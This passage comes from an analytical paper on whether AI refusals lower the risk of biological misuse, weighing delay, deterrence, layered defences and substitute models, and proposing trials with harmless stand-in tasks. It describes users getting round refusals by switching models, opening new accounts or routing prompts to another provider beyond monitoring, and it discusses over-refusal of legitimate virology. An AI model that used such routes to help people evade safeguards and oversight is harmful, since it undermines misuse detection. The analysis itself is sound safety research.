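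Delay makes detection more likely. Suppose a hostile project has a 2% chance of discovery each week. Over 20 weeks, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If refusals stretch the same project to 30 weeks, the chance rises to about 45%. These figures are invented, but the effect holds for any project that leaves traces while it runs. The product above omits this benefit, because delay helps even if the person eventually gets all the information.

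Refusals may also deter people. Someone who expects a ban or a report to the police may never start, and that success would not appear in the data. The five cases provide little support for deterrence, since the users they describe switched models or opened new accounts rather than stopping. But the cases include only people who persisted, so they can't show how many others gave up.

An AI company's safeguards are also only one layer of defence. Suppose refusals stop half of all hostile projects, account reviews catch half of the rest, and companies that sell laboratory materials catch half of what remains. One project in eight then gets through, even though each layer is weak. This calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If the same skilled people evade all three, up to half the projects could get through.

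The case for refusals is probably strongest for novices, who need help many times and can't easily judge whether a substitute model is reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about half of the participants with LLMs expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. A serious mistake by a permissive model might delay a novice by months.

### Why refusals may add little

The argument that selective refusal does not lower risk is strongest for skilled and organised users. They can find another model, and in BioTIER's comparison, permissive models answered nearly all of the restricted prompts. In Anthropic's first case, software automatically switched to another model, so a refusal barely delayed the scientists. If open models are only about four months behind closed ones, as SecureBio estimates, withholding an ability that only the leading models have may delay misuse by little more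 than four months.

The people whom refusals stop may pose little danger anyway. A novice who gives up after a few refusals would probably have failed in the laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, nearly all participants failed to complete the core sequence of tasks, with or without LLMs. Refusals would then mostly stop the people least likely to succeed, along with many students and virologists.

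Refusals can weaken detection. Once the platform in the first case sent its sensitive prompts to another company, Anthropic could no longer see them, and the other company may not have been monitoring them. A provider that blocks a wide range of legitimate virology also gives honest scientists a reason to switch providers, which leaves its investigators knowing less about what normal work in the field looks like.

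How much refusals reduce risk therefore probably depends on who is asking and what other providers do. The published cases are better evidence for the value of detection, and of confining users to weaker models, than for the claim that a refusal keeps information from a determined person. A refusal is likely to achieve little against a skilled group if nobody investigates it and competing providers answer the same question. A common minimum standard among providers would make substitutes harder to find and so raise L, though it wouldn't remove open models that people have already downloaded.

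### How to test the two cases

A trial could measure most of the chain without using hazardous biology. A provider would train a filter to treat a set of harmless laboratory tasks as restricted. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to different kinds of access, all of which include the internet. The table gives invented success rates for one intermediate step.

| Access to a leading model | Other AI models blocked | Other AI models allowed |
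|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| With safeguards on | 45% | 58% |
| With safeguards off | 60% | 60% |

In this example, the unguarded model raises success from 40% to 60%, so U is 20 points. The safeguard removes 15 of those points when people can't use other models, so R is about 0.75. When they can, it removes only two points, so L is 2/15, or about 0.13. This result would support the view that refusals add little. If the safeguard still removed close to 15 points with other models allowed, the opposite view would be right, at least for these tasks and people.

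If success rates match those in the table, the trial would need about 450 people in each of the four groups with a leading model to have an 80% chance of detecting that substitutes weaken the safeguard. That is 1,800 people across these groups, about 12 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Computer-based tasks would cost less, because each person could do several. The researchers should also recruit trained biologists and analyse their results separately, since refusals may affect them quite differently from novices.

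Measuring how refusals affect detection requires a different experiment. Testers could pose as hostile users on a provider's live system, again with harmless stand-in tasks, without investigators knowing which accounts were theirs. The provider would refuse half of the testers and quietly flag the other half while still answering them. Comparing the two groups would show whether refusals help investigators find hostile users or make them harder to find. The provider should also report how many ordinary scientists its investigators wrongly suspected.

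Neither experiment would measure deterrence, because volunteers don't face the bans and police reports that might put off a real attacker.
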